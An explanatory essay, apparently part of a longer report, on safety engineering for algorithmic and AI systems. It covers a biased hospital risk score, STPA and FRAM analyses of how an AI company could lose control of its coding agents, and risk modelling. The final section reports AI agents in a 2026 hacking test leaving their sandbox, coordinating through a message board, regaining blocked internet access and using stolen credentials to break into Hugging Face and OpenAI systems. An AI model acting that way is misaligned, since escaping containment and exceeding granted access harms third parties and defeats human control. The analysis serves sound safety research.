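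To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the top 3 per cent rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, or roughly from 530 places to 1,400, counting each patient once per year. A real product could not be expected to match this, because the simulation used illness counts from the year the software was meant to predict.

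Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could have compensated for errors in the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with a small correction, but by their own statistical test the difference could easily be due to chance.

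### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
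| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last, though all three were reasonably good at finding patients with high costs and patients with many illnesses. A developer comparing their overall accuracy might have thought the choice unimportant.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. This was a test on existing data, and in 2019 they were still planning to build the change into a future version.

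The repair needed no new mathematics of fairness. It did need somebody to recognise that cost was a poor measure of need.

### Tools and rules since 2019

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that care programmes in Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, typically still choose patients by predicted cost or hospital use. The University of California, Davis, built a model that predicts hospital stays and emergency visits instead. According to *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive Model*, its developers compared predictions with outcomes by race, gender and neighbourhood. Judging by the table above, hospital stays and emergency visits are probably a better target than total cost. But they still measure care received, so a sick person who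 stays at home will look healthy.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the 2019 case as a well-known example of "label bias", where the recorded outcome misrepresents the one people care about. Researchers have tried to detect label bias before a tool goes into use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* describes a method that needed only 1,024 patient records to pick the least biased of three targets, one of which was total cost, but someone still had to supply a better target for it to pick.

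A US federal regulation on discrimination in health care (Federal Register, 2024) now covers "patient care decision support tools", which can include software for predicting risk and allocating resources, according to Fierce Healthcare. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability, among other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Hospitals generally do not develop these tools themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

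Searching the inputs would not have helped much with the 2019 score. A hospital might have listed it for review because it used age and sex, but race was not an input, and the problem was in what the software predicted.

A court has since struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026). The other provisions remain in force, according to the government's June 2026 notice (PRIA's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*).

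Nakagomi (2026), in *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, notes that the impact assessments in the EU's AI Act and in Canada's rules happen mostly before or at deployment, and do not systematically track how a system affects the health of different groups. Nakagomi proposes an assessment that names who is responsible for this tracking and what should trigger a new review. But tracking a harm may not be enough to get it fixed. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, miss dangerously low levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White ones, and the fault persisted for well over a decade after researchers documented it.

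The comparison that exposed the problem with the 2019 score will also be harder to repeat on newer tools. A 2025 survey found that generative AI had become more common than predictive AI in US hospitals (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). A program that drafts letters or summaries produces no score, so researchers cannot compare Black and White patients who have the same one.

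### A worked illustration: three analyses of one score

Suppose a hospital had examined the score with safety engineering methods before using it. The following illustration is written in hindsight, so it cannot show that a real team would have found the problem.

The software passes a component test, which checks whether it meets its specification of predicting next year's costs from this year's claims. It would also pass if a more careful tester checked whether the cost predictions are equally good for Black and White patients.

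An FMEA scores only the failures the analyst thinks of, and those depend on how the analyst describes the software's function. If the function is "predict cost", the analyst will list failures such as missing claims and outdated prices. If it is "find the patients who most need extra care", the analyst has a reason to ask how the software could predict cost perfectly and still choose the wrong people, and may list "wrong target" as a failure. Rated 8 for severity, 10 for occurrence (it affects every ranking) and 9 for detection (accuracy checks do not reveal it), that failure would score 720 out of 1,000, which would make it a high priority.

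In an STPA, the analyst might list "patients miss care they need" as a loss. The hospital controls who gets a place, so one unsafe control action is withholding a place from someone sicker than the people who get one. The analyst then examines what feedback the hospital gets about the patients it left out, which is mainly their bills. A sick person who cannot get to a clinic has small bills, which make the low score look correct. The analyst would therefore require a regular check on the health of patients outside the programme, and the hospital would find the racial pattern if it broke the results down by race.

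STPA has the best chance of the three of catching the harm because its questions direct analysts to the people left out. It also seems practical, since the STPA of prescription monitoring in *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* led to specific design controls. But it could still miss the harm if the hospital's only listed loss were "the programme costs more than it saves", because predicting cost would then look like the right design.

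Kroll and colleagues class the case as an example of poor risk perception. They say the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of target concealed it. Leaving race out of the inputs may have made the score look safer than it was.

### How this harm differs from a crash

Investigators of the Uber crash in Tempe had a victim, a damaged car and a time of impact, but nobody can say when the risk score first did harm. The patients it harmed missed out on appointments and care from nurses that they may never have known about, and many would not have known the hospital was scoring them.

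Individual cases don't reveal the problem either. If a patient with five chronic conditions scores just below the cut-off, that may be bad luck, because the cut-off has to be somewhere. The pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of patients, which requires the hospital to record race even if the software ignores it. Incident databases are likely to miss harm like this because they rely on people noticing and reporting events.

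People also disagree about what counts as the loss, which rarely happens after a crash. A care programme has a limited number of places, so giving one to a sicker patient means refusing it to somebody else. Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting cost reasonable up to a point, since the programme existed partly to save money.

Choosing the sickest patients is not obviously right either. Sheth and colleagues note that a comatose patient on a ventilator may have very high predicted costs but can gain little from a care programme, while someone who has just started insulin may gain a lot. They studied 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State, where some clinics began ranking patients by how much the programme was likely to help them. Those clinics had about 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than clinics that kept ranking by risk. The clinics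 were not assigned at random, and some of the researchers worked for the company that ran the programme, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Defining benefit as fewer hospital visits also leaves out pain, disability and years of life.

A hospital could therefore defend putting the costliest patients first, or the sickest, or those it can help most, but it could not decide among these options by improving its predictions.

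### Widening the system

Dobbe argues that system safety can handle such harms if analysts extend the system's boundary beyond the model. For the risk score, that would mean including the doctors, the patients without a place, and the reasons some people receive less care. Dobbe bases this argument on seven lessons from Leveson. The right-hand column below continues the illustration by applying them to the hospital.

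| Leveson's lesson | What it could mean for the risk score |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Check who gets care as well as how accurate the cost predictions are |
| Accidents involve the whole system of people and technology, which a chain of events cannot describe | Set a constraint, such as giving equally sick patients the same chance of a place |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Write down the programme's goal, what the hospital can do, what feedback it gets and what it assumes about patients |
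| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Show doctors what the score predicts, so that they know when to overrule it |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include the supplier and its choice of target in the hazard analysis |
| Systems tend to drift towards higher risk | Audit enrolment every year |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Make it easy for a supplier to admit a fault and help to correct it |

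Dobbe's own example is the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. On this account, the authorities should have considered what a false accusation of fraud would do to a family's finances and health. They could then have written constraints against unjustified accusations and given families a proper way to contest them. The argument is convincing because debt is a foreseeable result of wrongly demanding money from people.

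The harm from the risk score was less obvious, but outsiders could have helped there too. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones. A specialist in health inequality might have objected as soon as the developer proposed cost as the target.

Dobbe also wants vulnerable people to take part in both design and oversight. Patients could say which losses matter to them, though they would need the hospital's data to see a pattern across groups. Companies may also fail to consult the right people. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of the US AI industry which found that consultation usually starts late and rarely includes people who are affected by a product but do not use it. Patients whom the score leaves out belong to that group. Dobbe acknowledges that safety methods can themselves impose power relationships,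 since whoever draws the diagram has a large influence on whose losses count.

### Whether the tool should exist

Rismani and colleagues object that neither FMEA nor STPA can determine whether a product should exist, and this objection still applies with a wider boundary. In this case, the question is whether a hospital should use an algorithm to ration nursing care at all, or pay for more places instead.

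Dobbe's partial answer is that writing out safety constraints can show when not to use AI. For example, a hospital that cannot find out what happens to the patients it leaves out has a good reason not to use the score. But this does not help when a tool meets every constraint and people still object to it.

A better reply is that aviation and other industries also had to settle contested values. No calculation shows that one accident in 10 million flight hours is acceptable. Kroll and colleagues recall that car makers and regulators dismissed injuries to pedestrians and to people thrown against the inside of a car until critics such as Ralph Nader argued that these injuries should count.

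Aircraft noise resembles the risk score more closely than a crash does. It affects people who may never fly, and any damage to their health builds up over years and is hard to trace to the noise in any one person. Engineers can measure the noise, but they can't calculate how much sleep a town should lose for the sake of an airport. Governments set limits after political argument, and manufacturers design aircraft to meet them.

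The reply shows that other fields also face questions that safety methods cannot answer. But in aviation, public authorities answer them and apply the answers to every manufacturer. With the risk score, a company chose the target and hospitals accepted it. The 2024 regulation forbids discrimination, but it does not specify whether hospitals should put the sickest patients before those they can help most. A team carrying out an STPA would have to make that choice itself when listing losses.

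## An AI company analysed as a control system

Anyone who carries out an STPA, whether of a hospital's risk score or an AI company, must decide whose losses count. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how an imaginary company that develops advanced AI, and uses it as an agent to write the company's own code, might lose control. Losing control here means that staff can no longer limit, check, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

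Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses to the company: its intellectual property, its ethical standards and safety policies, its reputation, its revenue, its legal standing, and human control over its code and infrastructure. They left out death or injury to the public, explaining that such harm is a loss to society and that mixing it with the company's losses would blur the boundary of the system.

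That reason is weak. In Leveson and Thomas's nuclear example, the analysis works even though the hazard is inside the power station and the deaths are in the nearest town. A company could add "harm to people outside the company" as a seventh loss without extending the analysis to all of society.

### Safety frameworks as control loops

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies publish safety frameworks, which consist mostly of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a specified level of dangerous capability, the company must add specified safeguards before going further.

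In Leveson's terms, such a framework describes a control loop. The company's managers are the controller, the model and its uses are the process they control, and the test results are their feedback. Their control actions include adding safeguards, delaying a release and withdrawing a model. Anyone can then ask the same questions about a framework that an engineer would ask about a chemical plant's controls, starting with who takes each action and how they find out whether it worked.

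### STECA: checking the plan for gaps

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), from a 2015 MIT thesis, is a method for asking these questions before a detailed design exists. It starts from a "concept of operations", a document that describes in general terms how people intend to run a system. The analyst breaks the document into control loops and checks whether each loop is complete, whether somebody is responsible for every safety need, and whether the controllers coordinate.

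AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their imaginary company. They combined material from the published frameworks, companies' reports on their models, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. They recorded a gap instead of guessing when part of a governance loop was missing from these sources.

The resulting control structure has 15 controllers, of which six are people or teams, five are AI systems and four are other technical controls. It fills a table of 21 rows, each with a controller, a control action, the process it acts on and the feedback that comes back. The analysis found about 50 gaps. Four control actions had no named executor:

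- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of AI, and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or replacing a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

SB 53 legally requires the company to produce the risk assessment and the incident reports, whoever does the work. But an outsider cannot check whether the person responsible has the information and authority to do it.

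Carlucci and colleagues also found that a named safety executive can expand the use of a model by allowing temporary deployment before a full audit is complete, but they found nobody with a matching power to reduce it. Their table partly contradicts this, because one row gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. A narrower version of the finding holds, because the sources say that the company has some ability to pause a model already in use but do not say who can order a pause.

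The sources also describe no feedback on either of this executive's decisions, so an outsider cannot tell how the executive would learn that an early deployment had been a mistake.

### From a loss to a constraint

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a much simpler structure, with three controllers (the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the AI agent) and seven control actions. They identified eight hazards, including an AI that has more permissions than its task requires and an AI that the company depends on in ways that prevent it from being shut down safely. The hazard they analysed most closely was a mismatch between a model and its safeguards.

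| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control over the company's code or infrastructure |
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
| Control action | Safety staff shut down a running copy of the model |
| Unsafe control action | They shut it down too late, after it has produced something harmful |
| Loss scenario | They see the need in time, but the company's decision procedure is too slow |
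| Constraint to prevent the hazard | The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy |
| Constraint if the hazard occurs | The company must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or limit what the model may do |
| Constraint if a loss follows | The company must stop the model, audit what it did, repair the harm, and validate new safeguards before restarting it |

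In this scenario the approval takes too long, although nothing has broken down. The staff are alert and the shutdown command works. The earlier analysis *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also singles out timing, because an AI can act much faster than the people who control it.

The first constraint restates the hazard as a requirement that safeguards match the model's capabilities, which is much easier to write than to meet. An engineer at Bhopal could have checked the constraint "the tank must stay cold" with a thermometer, but no instrument measures whether safeguards match a model's capabilities. The company has to infer those capabilities from tests, which may miss some of them. The constraint is still useful because it requires the company to decide what evidence of a match it would accept, and to look for that evidence again whenever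 the model changes.

### FRAM: ordinary variation that adds up

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts use it to look for accidents that can develop while everyone does their job acceptably. They describe the work as a set of functions, each with up to six aspects: what starts it (input), what it produces (output), what must already be true (precondition), what it uses up (resource), what regulates it (control) and its time limits (time).

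For example, one function in the study is accepting new code. Its input is a proposed change, its output is the company's updated code, and review rules control it. When the output of one function is an input, control or other aspect of a second, the two are coupled, and variation in the first affects the second. The analyst then asks what would happen if several functions were at the looser end of their normal range at the same time.

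Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions, one of which, setting policies and permissions, regulates four others. Over several months, managers might grant a series of exceptions to the rules and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of AI-written code grows. Each decision could be reasonable by itself, but managers make them all under the same pressure to work faster, so the decisions weaken several safeguards at once, as cost-cutting did at Bhopal.

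This drift would gradually produce the mismatch in the table above, but a model upgrade could produce it at once. Rismani and colleagues had already described this second problem for an image generator and its output filter.

FRAM was the worst fit of the three methods. It is meant for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only documents about how the work is supposed to happen. It normally assumes that machines behave consistently, an assumption the researchers had to drop for an AI agent. It also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best, so it would not cover a model that deliberately worked against its safeguards. The researchers discarded two of their initial patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed, and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

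### What public documents can support

A company may have safety practices that are missing from its published record. For example, it may have an experienced person in charge of pausing models and see no reason to publish the job description. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and they treat gaps in the record as reasons for disclosure, not as evidence of negligence.

The imaginary company might also have fewer gaps than a real company analysed by itself. Its controls come from several companies' documents, so a safeguard that only one company describes can count as present.

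The researchers acknowledge that different analysts would draw different structures from the same documents. Their own paper shows this variation, with 15 controllers in one analysis and three in another. Its main text links the mismatch hazard to two losses, while its appendix links it to all six. A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios for the STPA, and a second instance sorted them into about 30 types. The researchers checked this work but present the results as candidates, not a complete list.

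They had no data on how often anything happened, so they did not rank the hazards. They suggest that companies publish summary figures, such as the amount of AI-written code per reviewer and the number of exceptions to the rules in force, and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. This would help reveal drift, which a framework document cannot show because it describes the rules and not how closely people follow them.

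### Were the older methods rightly rejected?

Carlucci and colleagues considered and rejected several older methods. They rejected fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams because these trace accidents to failed parts and need a clear triggering event. A bow-tie diagram puts one dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They rejected HAZOP because it assumes a process with well-defined parts and a clear design intent, and FMEA because it examines components one at a time.

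The objection to fault trees is only partly right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes them as covering human errors and outside events as well as failed components. A fault tree could start from "the company does not stop the model in time" and branch into "nobody sees the need", "the decision takes too long" and "the order does not reach the right system". The second branch is the loss scenario from the STPA. But a fault tree poorly represents months of drift, in which no single event marks the start and many branches become more likely together.

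The case against HAZOP is weaker. A company's procedures have a clear design intent, even if a general-purpose model does not. If an executive is meant to approve each deployment after an audit, the guide words "no", "early" and "other than" give the deviations of no approval, approval before the audit, and approval by someone else. Carlucci and colleagues add that HAZOP does not deal with adversaries, but neither does FRAM, which they used.

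The reason for rejecting FMEA is the best of the three. FMEA puts its entries in separate rows, so it would hide the drift found with FRAM, which comes from many small changes happening together. An analyst could still use FMEA to list "decide whether to pause the model" as a function and find that nobody performs it.

None of this shows which method would have found the most, because the researchers did not try the rejected ones on the same company.

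### Event trees

Carlucci and colleagues also decided against estimating probabilities. The nuclear industry estimates them for accidents that happen too rarely to count, using probabilistic risk assessment. This method breaks an accident down into more common events, estimates how likely each one is, and combines the results. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safeguard works or fails.

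Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the systems that keep the containment building intact fail one time in 10. These numbers are invented, and the two failures are treated as independent for now.

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Calculation | Expected frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Holds | 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.9 | Once in about 1,100 years | Very little radioactivity escapes |
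| Works | Fails | 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.1 | Once in about 10,000 years | A small release |
| Fails | Holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | Once in about 110,000 years | The core melts, but the building contains most of the radioactivity |
| Fails | Fails | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | Once in 1,000,000 years | The core melts, with a large release |

The four frequencies add up to the original frequency of one pipe break in 1,000 years, because every break must end in one of these ways. Engineers often use a fault tree to work out the probability at a branch, such as the chance that emergency cooling fails.

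An event tree can also include a shared cause, if somebody has thought of it. Suppose both safeguards need electricity, and the supply fails in one pipe break out of 1,000. Adding electricity as the first branch doubles the estimated frequency of large releases, to about once in 500,000 years.

### The reactor study of 1975

The method's first large test was the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, directed the study, which took three years, about 60 people and some four million dollars. Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, had asked at the start, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" (American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

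Rasmussen's team could not estimate the risk of a core melt just by counting accidents, because American commercial reactors of the kind they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. By the $3/n$ rule, that record was consistent with a rate as high as one melt every 67 reactor-years, or one or two a year among the 100 plants expected by 1980.

Earlier safety analyses assumed that a plant's safety systems would work at some minimum level and did not consider what would happen if they failed completely. As the NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975) explains, Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and gave each a probability. They then looked for the few accident sequences that contributed most to the total risk.

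The study's summary put any given American's annual risk of being killed by a reactor accident at one in five billion. It said the estimated probabilities of nuclear accidents could be too high or too low by a factor of five. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the commission asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's reassuring tone. The commission then disavowed the summary.

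Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Rasmussen's team had identified operator error and small coolant leaks as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. The method's reputation recovered, and by 1982 the commission's chairman considered it important to licensing and to setting research priorities. In *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), NRC historian Tom Wellock attributes part of this success to a shift from proving that reactors were safe to making them safer.

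The study's ranking of accidents was therefore more useful than its total. Even if every probability is several times too low, an engineer can act on the finding that small leaks matter more than expected.

### Putting numbers on AI-assisted cybercrime

SaferAI, a research organisation, wants AI to follow the same path from words to numbers. Its researchers complain that the companies' if-then rules measure what a model can do and not how much harm would follow, so nobody can say whether the safeguards are sufficient. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model estimates the expected damage per year as

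$$R = N \times A \times P \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success. An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step does, so $P$ is the product of the chances of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the step before it has succeeded.

As a hypothetical example, if 100 groups each made 50 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeeded and each success caused $200,000 of damage, the damage would total $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the total would be about $101 million, or five times as much. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of two, the total will typically be off by a factor of four when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 16 when they are all in the same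 direction.

Murray and colleagues estimated the risk without AI from published data on cybercrime. They describe this data as sparse and inconsistent because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. To estimate how much AI adds to the risk, they approached 43 experts. Nine agreed to take part, enough to cover one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company.

The experts imagined an AI that could solve hacking problems from two standard tests, up to a given level of difficulty. For each factor and each level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten factors and five levels, the full scenario could require 50 sets of answers from each expert. The experts then discussed their answers with a facilitator and estimated again.

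For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which human experts also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower, and its estimates of the increase in total risk could differ from the human ones by more than a factor of ten.

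The human experts' estimates also varied widely. A few very high values pulled the average of their combined estimate of total risk above the middle half of the results. Some experts sensibly gave wide ranges when they disagreed with the group, but others were just as confident when they were far from everyone else. One expert's figure for an AI-assisted attack was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

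The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to reduce it in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the apparent reduction partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. The model's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the data without AI, which lowered the average even where its best guess had hardly changed. The apparent reduction is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect on crime.

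Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing numbers lets critics identify the estimate they disagree with, as critics of the reactor study could. This is an advantage over a phrase such as "meaningful assistance", which two people can accept while meaning different things. But the formula can also leave out something that nobody was asked to estimate. For example, more profitable attacks would attract more criminals, and heavy losses would make companies spend more on defence, but the models hold defences constant.

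### Other attempts

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) avoids some of this false precision. Assessors trace how a feature of an AI system could lead to harm in society, then place the risk in a broad band and record their assumptions. The bands are easier to defend than a single number but less useful for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack is to cross a stated threshold of harm. The estimate could then trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors leading into it. It can represent attackers and defences together, but a yes-or-no factor with $n$ yes-or-no causes needs up to $2^n$ probabilities, so ten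 causes could require 1,024 estimates. A standard network also cannot contain loops, such as attacks that lead to better defences, which then change the attacks. STPA was designed to analyse such loops, but it does not produce probabilities.

Many of the same researchers later held a workshop with 22 experts on the unsolved problems. One problem is that most current models treat their factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. The number of pairs that might be related grows from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten, so checking every relationship quickly becomes impractical. They also note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to do "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

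### Events that have never happened

All of these methods work least well for new kinds of accident. If nobody currently carries out a certain attack, $N$ and $A$ are zero, and multiplying them by any increase still gives zero. Someone has to guess how many attackers there would be once AI made the attack possible. Murray and colleagues call this a different problem from estimating how much an existing crime will grow, and say that entirely unforeseen attacks would need another approach.

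Carlucci and colleagues give three reasons for not quantifying the risk of loss of control: there is no agreed list of steps leading to it, a catastrophic case has never occurred, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature. The lack of a catastrophe does not by itself rule out an estimate. No American commercial reactor had melted down by 1975 either, which is why analysts used event trees to estimate the risk.

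The other two reasons matter more. Rasmussen's team knew which systems had to fail before a core could melt, because the physics of heat and water determined it. They also had some operating data on the parts, since valves are similar from plant to plant and open and close many times in normal use. Nobody has a similar list of what must fail before people lose control of an AI, and the next model may behave differently from the last.

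Researchers at SaferAI contributed to both the cybercrime models and the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, using numbers where records existed and control diagrams elsewhere. The two methods could be combined. A company cannot calculate how often it will need to stop a model in an emergency, but it can hold drills to test whether its staff could do so in time. By the $3/n$ rule, 60 successful drills in a row would support a failure rate of no more than one in 20, provided the drills resembled a real emergency and neither the model nor the procedure had changed since.

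## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face breach: was it a normal accident?

Carlucci and colleagues used a fictional company to study how an AI developer might lose control of its agents. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of its agents during a test of their hacking skills. The agents left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the breach as a normal accident, the kind that even flawless management cannot prevent in a complicated system. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit that November, calls the breach "entirely foreseeable".

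The two descriptions point to different remedies. If such accidents are inevitable, society has to redesign the technology, give it up or live with the accidents. If OpenAI could have foreseen this one, it needed to run its tests better.

### Perrow's theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of a normal accident after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and published it in a 1984 book. The accident began when the plant's main water pumps stopped. Backup pumps started, but a maintenance crew had left their valves shut, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. A relief valve opened, as designed, and then stuck open. The control panel showed only that the valve had been ordered to close, so the operators believed it was shut while coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. They also cut back the emergency cooling, because their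 instruments suggested the reactor had too much water. Each fault was small, but nobody had foreseen the combination, and the operators could not work it out in time.

Perrow blamed two properties of the system. One is interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. It often arises when one part does two jobs. In one of Perrow's examples, a heater warms a tank and also draws excess heat from a reactor. If the heater fails, the tank gets too cold and the reactor too hot, and the operator sees two problems that seem unrelated. The other property is tight coupling, a lack of slack between parts that lets a disturbance spread before anyone can step in.

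He sorted industries by these two properties, using his own judgement instead of measurements:

| | Simple, visible interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Mines, universities, research and development firms |

In Perrow's theory, normal accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. They are "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare. Perrow thought management could not eliminate them because people need freedom to investigate and improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling requires strict central control so that everyone reacts at once.

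Safeguards may not help either, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966 some of the fuel melted at the Fermi reactor near Detroit after a piece of metal came loose and blocked the coolant. The builders had added that piece late in the project as a safety measure.

### The case against inevitability

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations in Perrow's dangerous corner that rarely had accidents: aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company. Dietterich later recommended their work on high-reliability organisations to AI developers. It offered an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control, which is that the same organisation can be centralised at one moment and decentralised at the next. On a carrier's flight deck, officers give the orders in quiet periods, but when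 many aircraft are landing, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in a 1993 study of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support the optimists. But Sagan found a long list of close calls, some involving the safety systems themselves, and reached a conclusion closer to Perrow's.

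Either side would be hard to refute with evidence. If a nuclear plant runs for 40 years without a disaster, Perrow's supporters can say that its accident has not happened yet. The other side can say that a carrier that has a disaster was not a high-reliability organisation. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, complained in 1999 that Perrow's two properties were poorly defined and that his theory covered only a small class of accidents.

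Perrow agreed that few accidents qualify as normal accidents. He later wrote that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger did not. At Bhopal, managers had let one safeguard after another lapse, and before the Challenger launch, engineers had warned about the cold. Better management could have prevented all three disasters. So a disaster in a complex, dangerous industry is not automatically a normal accident. It depends on whether the people in charge could have understood the danger and had time to act.

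Researchers had applied normal accident theory to AI well before 2026. Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that even narrow AI systems are often opaque, networked and used in competition, so errors could spread quickly and be hard to detect or contain. Maas called large, cascading errors inevitable but thought policy could make them less likely and less damaging. In a 2023 essay, Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy judged that AI was already complex and would become tightly coupled as algorithms began to deal directly with each other. They thought a normal accident would eventually happen. Their forecast cannot be proved wrong because it has no date, but the hundreds of agents exchanging messages in 2026 were close to what they described.

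### Nine weeks of warnings

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off, because filters that block hacking would have concealed how well the models could hack. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report trace the trouble to training runs in May.

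| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on a shared server, asking other agents for a missing file | |
| Late May | Some reached the internet from an environment meant to block it | A team noticed an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents took control of the server during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to the test and the message board, and decided the test could continue |
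| 4–7 July | Heavy activity put the server out of action | Staff took it offline, closed the routes they knew of and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents rebuilt the message board and regained internet access | |
| 10–13 July | Agents found and used stolen or exposed credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems | |
| 19–21 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to stop the test, connect it with the attack and announce what had happened |

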